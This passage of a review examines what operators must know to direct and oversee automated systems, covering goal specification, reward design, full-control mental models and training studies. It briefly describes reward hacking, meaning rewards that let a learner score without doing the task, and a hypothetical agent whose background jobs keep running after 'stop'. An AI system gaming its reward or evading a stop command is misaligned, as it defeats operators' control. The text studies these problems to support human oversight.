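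Even a perfect translator could not know which meaning of "until" the operator had in mind. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool that helps determine the intended meaning. PICK collects several candidate formulas for one English description, typically from a language model, and finds concrete cases where they give different results. The user accepts or rejects each case, and PICK discards candidates that conflict with the answers. For the red light, it could show the sequence on, off, on, off. Rejecting this sequence counts against the faulty formula, and the user doesn't have to read the formula to do so.

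The clearest results come from tests with regular expressions, which are patterns that define what text a program accepts. Groups of 50 people either chose from a list of four candidates or judged examples with PICK. On a pattern for words made of the letters a and b, 22 per cent of those using the list were right, against 60 to 72 per cent of those using PICK. On a pattern for dates, all four candidates were wrong, and 26 per cent of the list group recognised this, against 66 to 70 per cent of PICK users. On a pattern for variable names, PICK made no significant difference.

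PICK enabled novices to do as well with LTL as people trained in the logic. Users made a median of 8 judgements when there were three candidates and 13 when there were nine, according to Prasad and colleagues' talk. However, *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often label examples wrongly, and proposes asking multiple-choice questions about a program's general behaviour instead.

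Another option is to have people fill in a form. The designers of ASQ-IT, a tool described in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), first let people ask about an agent's behaviour in their own words. Many of the questions were too ambiguous for a formal system, so the designers replaced free text with a fixed pattern that has blanks to fill in. The pattern limits what people can ask, but they don't have to learn logic to use it.

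Training is slower, and the evidence for it is mixed. After instruction, the AI students in the 2023 group answered 92 per cent of a set of LTL questions correctly. The engineering students still got 63 per cent of their written formulas wrong after a lecture, though their second test was harder than their first. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that bases its wrong answers on known misconceptions, so each mistake indicates what the learner has misunderstood. By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent of the answers wrong. These figures show which mistakes are common, but not whether practice corrects them.

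### Expectations that nobody writes down

A formula can be correct in what it includes and still leave out something the operator took for granted. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, give the example of asking someone to fetch an object while a baby is asleep nearby. Most people would move quietly without being told, but a robot will do so only if an engineer has written that expectation as an explicit constraint.

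The gap arises during both design and operation. During design, users do not mention such expectations because they seem obvious, and experts leave out steps that have become automatic for them. Engineers usually consider expectations one at a time, as problems come up. During operation, the user expects the machine to behave as a person would. Leahy and Siu list common expectations, mostly from psychology, for example that others will move efficiently towards their goals and adjust when conditions change.

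They propose a table that pairs these expectations with the robot's components, so that users and engineers can discuss each pairing before they build anything. For a self-driving car, the expectation of smooth movement would affect its path-planning software. People also expect others to look at whatever they are dealing with, so users and engineers would discuss how the car shows pedestrians that it has noticed them.

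Engineers sometimes decide to violate a user's expectation, and then they need to tell the user. Leahy and Siu's example is a robot that searches for a missing object by repeatedly updating its estimate of where the object probably is. The robot's path can look inefficient, and a user who doesn't know the method may be unable to predict its next move or may stop trusting it. Here the goal, "find the object", is fine, but the user doesn't know how the robot decides where to search.

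The sleeping baby example is harder to classify. The incomplete instruction looks like a writing error, but the person left out the constraint because they mistakenly believed the system would supply it. Someone who knew the robot follows only explicit constraints would have reason to write more of them, but might still not think of them all. Leahy and Siu's proposal is theoretical, and they leave testing it to future work.

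### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the formula that calculates that reward, usually after each step. It resembles the goal function of a planning system, but it affects behaviour through learning, so the designer has to predict what the system will learn from it.

A designer can find some errors in a reward function without understanding that process. Suppose a car gets 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points for a crash. Dividing the penalty by the reward per kilometre shows that the car scores more by driving than by staying parked as long as it crashes less than once every 100 kilometres. A designer who would never accept a car that crashes almost that often has chosen the wrong numbers.

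Designers rarely derive the numbers in this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) examined ten papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. The teams behind eight of the papers described how they designed their rewards, and all eight used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained a car in simulation, and changed the weights or the terms until the car drove acceptably.

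This process fits the reward to whatever conditions the designer tests. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues note that designers have particular training scenarios in mind, and that the same reward may lead to unwanted behaviour in new ones, such as unfamiliar terrain. Intuition is a poor guide to which scenarios to add. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), which used simulated designers, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, although a standard measure rated such roads as easy.

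A designer who adjusts a reward function by trial and error also fits it to one learning algorithm. An algorithm usually has a discount factor, a number below 1 by which it multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Suppose a warehouse robot can carry only one parcel and must choose between a parcel worth 2 points now and a parcel worth 10 points that takes ten steps to reach. With a discount factor of 0.9, the distant parcel is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, so the robot goes to get it. With a factor of 0.8, it is worth about 1.1, so the robot takes the nearer one. A designer who wanted the robot to fetch the distant parcel and tested only with 0.9 would think the reward function was finished.

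*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found such overfitting in practice. In computer experiments, a reward function that suited one algorithm, or one choice of settings, could work badly with another. The researchers then observed reinforcement-learning experts designing rewards, and the experts also produced overfitted ones.

The experts also tended to make the mistake of judging how good each situation was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points for finishing a room, which ends its run, and 1 point for each minute it spends beside dirt. It would collect 60 points by staying beside the dirt for an hour without cleaning it, but at most 15 by finishing after five minutes. The rewards seem right when each situation is judged on its own, because finishing is worth ten times as much as a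 minute beside the dirt.

These experts understood the goal and could write a valid formula, but they misjudged what a learning algorithm would do with it. Unlike the people who misread "until", they misunderstood the system. Misunderstanding the system is harder to separate from misreading the formula here than in LTL, because an LTL formula means the same thing whichever planner uses it, while the effect of a reward function depends on the algorithm. Knox and colleagues found that only one of the ten driving papers fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run, so readers of the other nine could not have known exactly what goal the car had been given.

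A reward can also match the goal but give the machine nothing to learn from. If a robot hand earns a point only for screwing a cap onto a bottle, it may never do so by chance, and then it can't learn what earns the point. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) measured both problems in rewards that two automated systems wrote for 20 tasks with robot hands. Between 13 and 21 per cent of the rewards gave the learner no useful signal, while 5 to 10 per cent let it score highly without completing the task. Rewards written by people may fail at different rates.

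Operators without technical training rarely write reward functions, but the findings still affect them. If a developer replaces the algorithm but keeps the reward, what operators learned from the old version may no longer apply.

### Tying words to sensors

Even a perfectly worded goal contains words that the machine has to connect to something it can measure. *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (Grimm, Hartzog and Smart, 2017) proposes a way to write specifications that makes these connections explicit. The method relies on a procurer, who understands the users' work and the available technology well enough to put an application together, and on developers, who build the sensors and algorithms.

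The procurer first lists the objects, actions and attributes that matter, then the relationships among them, and then the assumptions with their expected ranges, such as "hot" meaning 35 degrees or more. Finally, the procurer describes complete scenarios. In return, the developer has to explain which sensors will recognise each object or activity, and how. Each term is then tested separately.

Grimm and colleagues work through the example of a robot that guards a factory at night. The specification contains the following translations, among others:

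| Word in the specification | What the robot uses |
|---|---|
| Person | A person-shaped blob in the view of an infrared camera |
| Equipment | An obstacle, other than a wall, that a knee-high laser detects |
| Security pass | A radio tag within ten feet |

The developer must also disclose known weaknesses. For example, the laser can miss tall, thin objects and fails in bright daylight. The procurer might then have staff keep tall, thin objects in containers, or the developer might add a vertical laser. The procurer learns about a limit of the system without having to learn how lasers work. The tests are statistical and might require the robot to detect 80 per cent of intruders and raise at most one false alarm in a given number of patrols.

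The exercise also exposes errors in the goal itself. Under the first version, the robot must confront any person it detects. Because it keeps detecting the same person, it would confront them repeatedly, so the procurer has to add an instruction to track people. The procurer could have found this writing error without knowing anything about infrared cameras. Grimm and colleagues call such mistakes semantic failures. They use the term warning failure for cases where nobody tells users about an avoidable problem, which leaves an operator with a false picture of the machine.

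Grimm and colleagues propose the framework and illustrate it with the guard robot, but they have not tested it with real teams. Another weakness is that users deal only with the procurer, not directly with the developer, so a night guard will learn that the laser fails in bright light only if the procurer passes the warning on.

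## What is the least an operator must know to keep control?

A guard who works with a security robot should know that its laser fails in bright daylight, but a list of such warnings doesn't show whether he knows enough. Finding out requires comparing everything the robot can do with everything the guard expects of it. Specialists in formal methods, who use mathematics to check designs, have worked out how to make this comparison for machines with levers, buttons and displays.

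An automation surprise occurs when a machine behaves differently from what its operator expects. One kind is mode confusion, where the operator thinks the machine is in one mode when it is in another. For example, a driver may think the cruise control is off when it is still on. Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani developed a systematic way to find simple interfaces that do not cause mode confusion. Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, extended the idea from modes to everything the operator can do or notice. They also showed how to calculate the smallest mental model an operator needs to avoid automation surprises.

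### The full-control condition

Combéfis and Pecheur describe a machine as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. Commands are actions the operator takes, such as pressing a button. Observations are machine actions the operator can notice, such as a beep. Internal actions are changes the operator can neither make nor notice. The operator's mental model is a second set of states, usually smaller, linked only by commands and observations.

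Suppose the operator has pressed some buttons and heard some beeps. This history takes the machine to a state s and the mental model to a state m. Let C be the set of commands available in a state and O the set of observations that can come next. The mental model gives full control if, after every history that the machine and the model share,

C(m) = C(s) and O(s) ⊆ O(m)

The operator always knows exactly which commands the machine will accept, and the machine never does anything noticeable that the operator thought impossible at that point.

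The condition is stricter about commands than about observations because different mismatches have different consequences. *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) distinguishes four kinds of mismatch.

| Mismatch | Consequence | Allowed under full control? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine does something the operator did not expect | The operator may not know how to react, for example to an alarm | No |
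| The operator expects an observation that never comes | The operator may wait for it in vain | Yes |
| The operator does not know that a command is available | The operator cannot use that function | No |
| The operator tries a command that is not available | The operator expects a response that never comes | No |

A computer can test a mental model by checking that every pair of states the machine and the model can reach together meets the condition. The test assumes that the operator notices and remembers every observation and always acts on the mental model. Full control is therefore the minimum for an ideal operator, and a real one may also need reminders.

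### Three states or five

Combéfis and Pecheur illustrate the method with Heymann and Degani's example of a large vehicle with a semi-automatic transmission. The transmission has three levels, low, medium and high, and the driver changes level by pushing a lever up or pulling it down. Within a level, the transmission changes gear by itself as the speed changes, and the driver can hear these changes. Low has three gears, medium has two and high has three, which makes eight states.

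A driver might think of the transmission as having only three states, one for each level. Suppose the vehicle is in the first low gear and shifts up twice. If the driver now pushes the lever up, the transmission goes to high, whereas from either of the other low gears it would have gone to medium. The three-state model allows both results, so the driver may believe the vehicle is in medium and try to push the lever up again. The model fails the test because the only command available in high is to pull the lever down.

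To find the smallest model that passes, an algorithm first groups the states that accept the same commands. It splits a group if the same command leads from some of its states to one group and from others to a different group. It does the same for observations, but ignores any state in which the observation can't occur. It stops when no group needs splitting.

| Step | Low gears | Medium gears | High gears |
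|---|---|---|---|
| Group by available commands | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Split by where "push up" leads | {1, 2}, {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Split by where an upward gear shift leads | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |

The first row is the driver's three-state model. The next step separates the third low gear from the other two, because pushing the lever up from there leads to high. The last step separates the first low gear from the second, because one upward shift from second gear, but not from first, changes what the lever will do.

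The result has five states. The driver has to keep track of the gears in low, but can ignore them in medium and high. He could do this by listening for each shift, or the manufacturer could fit an indicator so that he doesn't have to.

### What the owner of an air conditioner can ignore

Combéfis and Pecheur also modelled an air conditioner from its user manual. It can be off, cool the air, remove humidity or just run its fan, and they gave it five settings each for temperature and humidity. Their description had 154 states and 885 transitions, and the smallest full-control model had 27 states and 150 transitions. The owner can ignore the fan speed, the air swing and whether the machine is actively cooling. But she has to know the temperature setting, because the "up" button is unavailable at the highest setting and the "down" button at the lowest.

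That requirement seems excessive, since pressing "up" at the highest setting does no harm. It results from how the researchers described the buttons. If they had described that press as a command the machine accepts with no effect, the owner could have ignored the temperature as well.

The size of the smallest full-control model also depends on how detailed the description is. Combéfis later analysed a much larger description of the same appliance, again with five settings for temperature and humidity. It had 194,400 states, and the smallest full-control model had 1,080. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how much the owner has to learn, both because it varies with the level of detail and because people learn rules rather than lists of states. A single sentence such as "Each press raises the temperature by a degree, up to 20" covers several states.

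Full control also does not depend on what the owner wants. Someone who dislikes draughts needs to know the fan speed, which the smallest model leaves out. To address this, the method lets designers label the machine's states with modes and require that the operator always know the current mode and the one that will follow each action. If they labelled the fan speeds as modes, the owner's model would have to include them. Knowing the mode is not enough for full control, because an owner who knows only which of the four operating modes the air conditioner is in can still press "up" when that action is unavailable.

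A system can also have more than one smallest model. The 2009 paper assumed that if state B can share a group with C, and C with D, then B can share one with D. Combéfis corrects this in his thesis. Suppose all three states accept the same commands. A beep in B leads to a state where only "start" works, a beep in D leads to a state where only "stop" works, and C never beeps. C can share a group with either B or D, but B and D cannot share one with each other. Two operators could therefore learn different models of the same machine, each sufficient and as small as possible.

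### When training cannot help

Some machines have no full-control model. *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control* (Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, 2017) gives the example of a device that people can turn on and off, but that sometimes changes, without any sign, to a state in which they have to unplug it before it will restart. An owner can learn from a manual that this happens, but not whether it has just happened.

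A full-control model exists only if the machine is "full-control deterministic", meaning that whenever the same history of commands and observations can lead to different states, those states accept the same commands. The operator then doesn't need to know which of those states the machine is in. For example, a printer may or may not clean itself after a job, but its owner can ignore the difference if the printer accepts the same commands either way. If the condition fails, the designers have to change the machine or its interface. A warning light on the device that needs unplugging would be enough, because the owner could then tell the two states apart.

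The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, had a flaw of this kind. It gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of these accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then edited it so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values, but the machine used the old ones.

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, prove that the operator could not have known the machine was ready to treat. They use epistemic logic, a mathematical account of knowledge. In its standard form, a person knows a fact if it is true in every situation she can't tell apart from the actual one. The operator can make the same edits and see the same screen in two treatments, even though the machine processes the edits before she starts one treatment and not before she starts the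 other. The machine is ready only in the first case, but because she can't tell the two apart, she doesn't know in either case that it is ready.

Moses and Shamo describe what real operators know as bounded knowledge, which they build up in three layers. The operator first reads the display, then draws conclusions that take no effort, such as which of two numbers is larger, and finally applies the rules in her mental model once. She can't derive anything further from the results, because operators of complex systems rarely have time for long chains of reasoning. Standard epistemic logic instead assumes a perfect reasoner, who knows everything that follows from what she knows and would know the result of a chess match after the first move.

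An operator's bounded knowledge is satisfactory if it meets two requirements. It must be sound, which means that whatever she concludes is true. It must also be adequate, which means that whenever the system's behaviour is unacceptable, she knows that it is:

bad ⇒ K(bad)

Moses and Shamo describe an aircraft whose only wheel indicator is for "wheels up". When the indicator is off, the wheels may be locked down or still moving. The pilot's knowledge is inadequate, no matter how well she is trained, because she can't tell whether the aircraft is ready to land.

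They also prove that an operator with sound knowledge knows only what a perfect reasoner with the same information would know, so the argument about the two treatments applies to real people. If a perfect reasoner can't tell that the Therac-25 is about to use the wrong dose, no amount of training will enable a hospital technician to do so. An indicator that shows whether the machine has processed the edits makes the operator's knowledge satisfactory. But Moses and Shamo do not recommend adding a display for every fact an operator needs.

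Adequacy sets a different minimum from full control. The operator has to recognise every unacceptable state but doesn't have to know every command. This standard suits someone who delegates work and steps in only when it goes wrong, although recognising a problem is not much use if she doesn't know the command that would fix it. Adequacy is also very demanding outside a closed machine. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car would have to know about every danger the car had missed.

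### An autopilot, one piece at a time

Indicators can also reduce what operators have to remember. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) applies the full-control method to a partial model of a Boeing 777 autopilot, built with a NASA tool for designing interfaces. Combéfis describes the analysis in detail in his thesis. One small part of the model covers the knob that sets the target speed, which he restricted to between 248 and 252 knots. If the pilot can't see the target speed, the smallest full-control model has five states, because she has to remember how far she has turned the knob. If she can see it, she needs only one state and the rules that she can turn the speed up if it is below 252 and down if it is above 248.

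A larger piece had 7,680 states, and its smallest full-control model had 25 when the pilot could see none of the variables. When she could see nearly all of them, the model needed only one state but had 10,270 transitions, each pairing an action with a particular set of readings. Displaying more variables can therefore reduce what an operator must remember while increasing what she must read.

The method also found a possible mode confusion. After the pilot presses the speed knob, the autopilot holds the current speed, but it can then switch by itself to maintaining a target speed. A pilot who couldn't see this change would not know which mode the autopilot was in. Because the model was simplified, the finding is a reason to check the design, not evidence that Boeing 777 pilots are confused.

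Combéfis and colleagues had to analyse the model in pieces because the whole, with 38 tables of rules, was too large. Every added variable multiplies the number of states, so they left out tables and narrowed the range of some variables. Narrowing a range can hide behaviour that occurs only outside it. A pilot who learned a model of each piece might also be surprised by what happens when the pieces interact.

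### Teaching the model in parts

A full-control model guarantees control only once the operator has learned all of it. In *Tasks Decomposition of System Models for Human-Machine Interaction Analysis*, Maudoux, Combéfis and Pecheur (2015) point out that new staff would be useless until then, and that some systems may be too complex for any one person. They propose teaching the model in parts, each safe to use by itself.

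Their later chapter explains how. Maudoux and colleagues begin with a weaker condition, which they call control:

C(m) ⊆ C(s) and O(s) ⊆ O(m)

The operator no longer has to know every available command, but still has to allow for every observation. Someone who doesn't use a machine at all needs to know only what it might do by itself. For example, a person with a phone on his desk should know that it may ring.

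Maudoux and colleagues divide a simple model of a nuclear reactor into seven units. The first covers starting and stopping the reactor. They add to each unit all the observations that could occur while a trainee is using it, so the first unit also includes warnings of high and low pressure. They prove that each unit, or any combination of units, gives control, and that all the units together give full control. They suggest using the smallest possible number of units as a measure of how hard a system is to learn.

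"Control" here means only that nothing surprises the operator, not that she can get the result she wants. A pressure warning would not surprise a trainee who had learned only the first unit, but she wouldn't know what to do about it. Maudoux and colleagues say she could read the manual or ask a more experienced colleague, but in their reactor a delay after a warning leads to an emergency shutdown. They treated the delay as a command, as if the reactor would wait until the trainee chose to let time pass, and they acknowledge that modelling time properly needs more advanced techniques.

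The theory also assumes that people combine what they learn without error or loss. Maudoux and colleagues have not yet compared their units with real training material, and experiments are needed to test whether teaching people about a system improves their control of it.

### Does a good controller need a model?

Conant and Ashby seem to give a more general answer in their 1970 paper on the good regulator theorem, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title is right, an operator who controls a machine well must have a model of it.

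A regulator, in their sense, is anything that responds to a system in order to keep the outcome steady. The state of the system and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. The best regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises their entropy:

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator achieving the lowest possible entropy always responds to the same system state in the same way. Its response is therefore a function of the system's state, and they call this function a model.

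The proof is short. Suppose a regulator responds to a cold room by sometimes bringing it to 18 degrees and sometimes to 20. It could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing whichever temperature is more common overall. So the best regulator always produces the same outcome from the same state. If two responses to a state have the same outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one.

Critics, including John Wentworth in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), argue that this is much less than the original paper's title suggests. The "model" can be just two rules, to heat the room if it is cold and cool it if it is hot, which someone could follow without knowing anything about heat. If opening a window brought the room to 20 degrees whatever its state, the best regulator would always open the window, and its behaviour would contain no information about the room. The measure of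 success is also odd, since a regulator that always froze the room would produce an outcome with zero entropy and so count as perfect. Finally, the theorem assumes that the regulator can respond to the system's actual state. It does not explain how the regulator finds out what that state is, which was the whole problem for the Therac-25's operator.

The theorem shows only that an operator needs a list of responses, such as "if the car slows down at a flooded lane, take over". Full-control models are similar, in that the driver of the large vehicle knows what the lever will do in each low gear but doesn't need to know how a gearbox works. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, both results require a functional model, but neither shows that operators need a structural one.

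Both results also rely on a complete description of the machine. When a sensor wears out, as happened at NASA's water recovery plant, the machine can behave in ways the description leaves out. The guarantee of full control then no longer applies, and the operator may need to know how the machine works inside to find the fault.

### Commands and observations when the operator sets goals

Combéfis and his colleagues studied machines that people direct with commands. Applying their method to goals goes beyond their papers, and the version suggested here is untested.

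The definitions apply fairly easily to an AI system controlled by goals. Commands would include setting a goal, changing a weight, vetoing a plan and stopping the system. Observations would include a proposed plan, a progress report, an alert or a visible movement. Internal actions would include a change in the system's estimate of a risk, or a new plan that it doesn't show to the operator.

But with these definitions, the full-control condition requires almost no knowledge of the system. Many goal-based systems accept the same commands at all times, since the operator can always type a new goal or press "stop". The smallest full-control model of such a system has just one state, in which every command is available and any observation may follow. An operator with this model would never be surprised, because she would have no expectations. The transmission driver had to learn more because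 the lever's commands depend on the level.

To make the method useful for goals, designers could label states by the outcomes the operator cares about, the same way they label modes. Suppose a passenger can always choose between two commands, "drive me there" and "let me drive". The car can take a fast mountain road or a slow valley road. It was sold without data on snowy roads, but an update may add it later. If the passenger cares only about safety, there are four states to consider.

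| Weather | Snow data? | Result of "drive me there" | Final group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | No | Mountain road, safe | 1 |
| Snow | No | Mountain road, dangerous | 2 |
| Dry | Yes | Mountain road, safe | 3 |
| Snow | Yes | Valley road, safe | 3 |

All four states have the same available commands, so grouping them by command puts them together. Labelling them "safe" or "dangerous" separates the second state, where it is snowing and the car has no snow data, from the others. The algorithm then checks what happens when it starts to snow. A car on a dry road ends up in danger if it has no snow data and stays safe if it has, so the two dry states need separate groups. No further split is needed, which leaves three groups. The passenger has to know whether the car has snow data and, if it doesn't, whether it is snowing, but she doesn't need to know how the car compares the two roads.

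If the car installs the update without notifying her, no mental model is sufficient. Her history with the car could be the same whether or not the update has been installed, so she can't tell from it whether "drive me there" is safe when it snows. She could drive herself whenever it snows, but then she would get no benefit from the update. The manufacturer can solve the problem by sending her a message when the update is complete.

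The least an operator must know to control a machine by goals also depends on the labels, and therefore on what she wants as well as on the machine. A passenger who wants to see the mountains cares which road the car takes. The two states in the third group would then need different labels, and she would have to know the weather even after the update.

Engineers would struggle to write down the states of a learned system. A language model's next action can depend on all the text it has received so far. That text is made of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it is 1,000 tokens long and each token can be any of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts. One of Combéfis's algorithms avoids splitting states by building the operator's model gradually, checking which sequences of actions are possible. But it needs a complete description of the machine for this, and in his tests it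 ran out of time or memory on both air-conditioner models he tried.

Many learned systems also choose partly at random, so the same history can lead to a good action one time and a bad one the next. The full-control condition doesn't account for probabilities, so it treats an alarm that sounds once in a million uses the same as one that sounds every day. A version for learned systems would have to let the operator be wrong with some small probability, which someone would have to choose.

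The method may be more practical for the ordinary software around a learned system. An AI agent may be running, paused or waiting for approval, and it may or may not have permission to spend money. Engineers can list these states even if they can't list those of the language model. Suppose "stop" ends the task on the screen but not jobs the agent has left running in the background, and the screen doesn't show those jobs. Users then can't tell whether "stop" has ended all the agent's work, and training won't help them. The engineers have to show background jobs on the screen or make "stop" end them too.

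## Does teaching people how a system works make them better at directing it?

Knowing how a system works helps people most when they have to work out what to do themselves, such as after a fault, and much less when they already have steps to follow. It doesn't reliably make them better at catching the system's mistakes. In one recent experiment, people who had learned more about the system let more mistakes through.

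Combéfis and his colleagues calculated what an operator has to know, but they didn't test whether people who learn it do better. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied that question since the early 1980s. They usually teach one group only how to use a machine, which gives that group a functional model. They teach another group both how to use it and how it works, which adds a structural model.

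### Learning a control panel

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to make a light flash on a panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two buttons and four lights. Everyone learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults. Half, the rote group, learned only the steps. The other half, the model group, first learned how the device worked from a description and a diagram based on *Star Trek*.

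In the description, the panel fired a spaceship's energy weapons, called phasers. Power flowed from the ship to a booster, then to a main and a secondary accumulator, which stored it. The selector determined which accumulator supplied the phasers. The booster and the main accumulator each had a light that showed it was working, but the secondary accumulator had none. The description didn't explain how a booster or an accumulator works. The phasers were fictional, and a laboratory computer controlled the panel's lights.

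The model group took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, and the rote group took 270. Most of the difference came from three procedures, the only ones where the gap between the groups was statistically significant.

| Procedure | Model group (seconds) | Rote group (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire from the main accumulator (learned first) | 260 | 427 |
| Main accumulator broken, so switch to the secondary | 183 | 390 |
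| Secondary accumulator broken, so switch to the main | 137 | 380 |
| Phasers broken, so report a fault | 374 | 347 |
| Average of all ten | 194 | 270 |

Someone who knows that the device has two accumulators can see why they should try the other when one doesn't work. The rote group had to memorise switching between them as another list of steps.

Kieras and Bovair then took the diagram away and tested everyone three times, twice on the same day and once a week later. Over the three tests, the model group responded correctly 80 per cent of the time and the rote group 67 per cent. A week after training, the gap was smaller, at 78 per cent against 71. The model group also carried out the procedures faster, in about 17 seconds compared with 20 for the rote group.

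The model group was better at skipping unnecessary steps in its instructions. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put such steps in some of the procedures. If the booster was broken, for example, its light stayed off when the power came on and the phasers could not fire, but the instructions still told people to set the selector and press the button before reporting the fault. A week after training, the model group took a shortcut on 48 per cent of the occasions that allowed one, compared with 16 per cent for the rote group.

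The model group needed an average of 1,141 seconds, or 19 minutes, to study the description and answer every quiz question correctly. They then saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so their training took six minutes longer overall. At 76 seconds saved per procedure, they would need about 15 procedures to make up the study time, if the later ones saved as much as the first ten.

The lesson also failed to help with some faults. If the main accumulator's light is on but the phasers don't fire, the phasers must be broken, and switching to the secondary accumulator is pointless. Most people in both groups switched anyway. A week after training, only 11 per cent of the model group's responses to this fault were correct, against 21 per cent of the rote group's. The model group had learned everything they needed to diagnose the fault, but in the quiz, many had struggled with what that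 light meant. The diagnosis also takes several steps of reasoning, and Moses and Shamo assume that busy operators rarely have time for it.

Knowing the mechanism even encouraged one kind of mistake. People in the model group sometimes decided that the device couldn't work and never pressed the button, although pressing it would have shown them what to do next. This was the first error in about 49 of their 174 failed attempts, compared with about 15 of the rote group's 300. An operator who can veto a machine's plans might similarly reject one that would have worked.

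Kieras and Bovair argue that the model group was not simply more motivated, because the two groups made different kinds of errors. But the model group had a 19-minute lesson that the rote group did not. To find out whether learning the mechanism is a better use of that time than extra practice, the experiment would have needed a third group that spent 19 minutes practising.

### Working out the steps

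In a second experiment, ten other people received no procedures and had to find out for themselves how to make the light flash, thinking aloud as they did so. Five of them had learned the mechanism first.

Those five all began with the main accumulator, which takes at least seven actions, and needed 7.4 actions on average. Four of the other five began with the secondary accumulator, which takes only five actions, and needed 26 on average. When faults were introduced, people who knew the mechanism took an average of 9.2 actions to deal with each one on the first run, compared with 23.1 for the rest.

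Practice closed most of this gap. By their third run, the people who hadn't learned the mechanism needed 8.2 actions per fault, about the same as the others had needed on their second run. They improved by experimenting on the machine, which is harmless with a panel of lights but would be dangerous with a radiotherapy machine.

In the recordings, people who knew the mechanism explained their actions by the flow of power. One tried to fire before switching the power on, to see whether the accumulators still held a charge. He was wrong, but his idea was sensible given what he had learned. People who didn't know the mechanism worked from left to right or tried every combination. Some decided the device behaved at random or suspected the experimenters of tricking them.

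Kieras and Bovair conclude that knowing how a device works helps only if it lets people infer what to do. In their view, relevance to that inference matters far more than depth. Almost everyone can use a telephone without knowing how the network connects a call, because that knowledge doesn't help them work out which buttons to press. The phaser story was shallow and fictional, but it helped because it linked the switches to one another and to the lights.

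By this standard, knowing that a self-driving car finds its lane by the painted markings is relevant to its owner. Knowing how the camera turns light into an image is deeper knowledge, but it wouldn't tell her when to take over.

Kieras and Bovair expect knowing how a device works to help people when they start using a new device, look for a fault, pursue a new goal, keep a broken machine running or look for a more efficient method. It can also help someone reconstruct a procedure after a long break. They expect little benefit if the device is simple or the operator has practised the procedure well. They also warn that people can learn a mechanism wrongly, and that some mechanisms may be too complex to be worth learning.

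### When people already have the steps

Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran found a similar pattern in 1983 with a calculator that holds numbers in a stack. People who learned how the stack worked did about as well as others on routine problems but better on problems that required them to invent a method.

An experiment at Virginia Tech produced a result that seems to conflict with Kieras and Bovair's. Staderman (2003), in *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, put a version of the phaser panel on a computer screen and had students carry out 30 operations each. One group saw only the panel, and the other four saw one of these displays:

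- the panel with a diagram of the energy flow below it
- the panel with arrows pointing to each step
- a diagram of the energy flow that they could operate directly
- the same working diagram with arrows

The students with the plain panel were the fastest and made the fewest errors. Staderman had expected the students who saw the panel with arrows to do best on both measures.

Kieras and Bovair's participants had to learn the procedures and recall them later without the diagram. Staderman's students, by contrast, had a printed list of seven procedures and could also bring up the steps on the screen, so they had to choose a procedure but never had to remember or invent one. The extra graphics gave them more to look at but little information they needed. The students also came from computer science and engineering courses, so they may have found the plain panel easier to use than most people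 would.

Staderman's result is therefore weak evidence against teaching people a mechanism before they start work, but better evidence against assuming that an on-screen diagram will help them while they work. The analysis of the Boeing 777 autopilot suggested a similar drawback, since displaying more variables left pilots with less to remember but more to read.

### Steering a music recommender

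A music recommender is closer to goal-based control than a control panel, which takes commands. In 2012, Kulesza and colleagues tested AuPair, an internet radio service they had built. A listener starts a station by naming an artist, and AuPair chooses the songs. The listener can tell it to prefer or avoid music that matches certain words, such as "garage rock", or set limits, such as no songs from the 1980s.

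All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on using AuPair, and 30 of them had another 15 minutes on how it worked. Those 30 learned, for example, that AuPair compares artists by the words people use to describe them and gives more weight to unusual words. This is relevant knowledge by Kieras and Bovair's standard because a listener who has it can infer that "Merseybeat" will steer a station more effectively than "oldies".

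Participants then used AuPair at home for five days. Before and after, they answered six questions about which action would best achieve a given aim, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. Kulesza and colleagues combined correctness and confidence into one score. The group given the extra 15-minute lesson scored higher both times, so the lesson had a lasting effect on understanding. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so using the system had almost no effect.

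Using AuPair did make the group without the extra lesson more confident. Their average confidence that they understood the system rose from 4.5 out of 7 on the first day to 5.25 by the fifth, about the same as the group with the extra lesson. By then, a manager could not have told the groups apart by asking listeners whether they understood the system.

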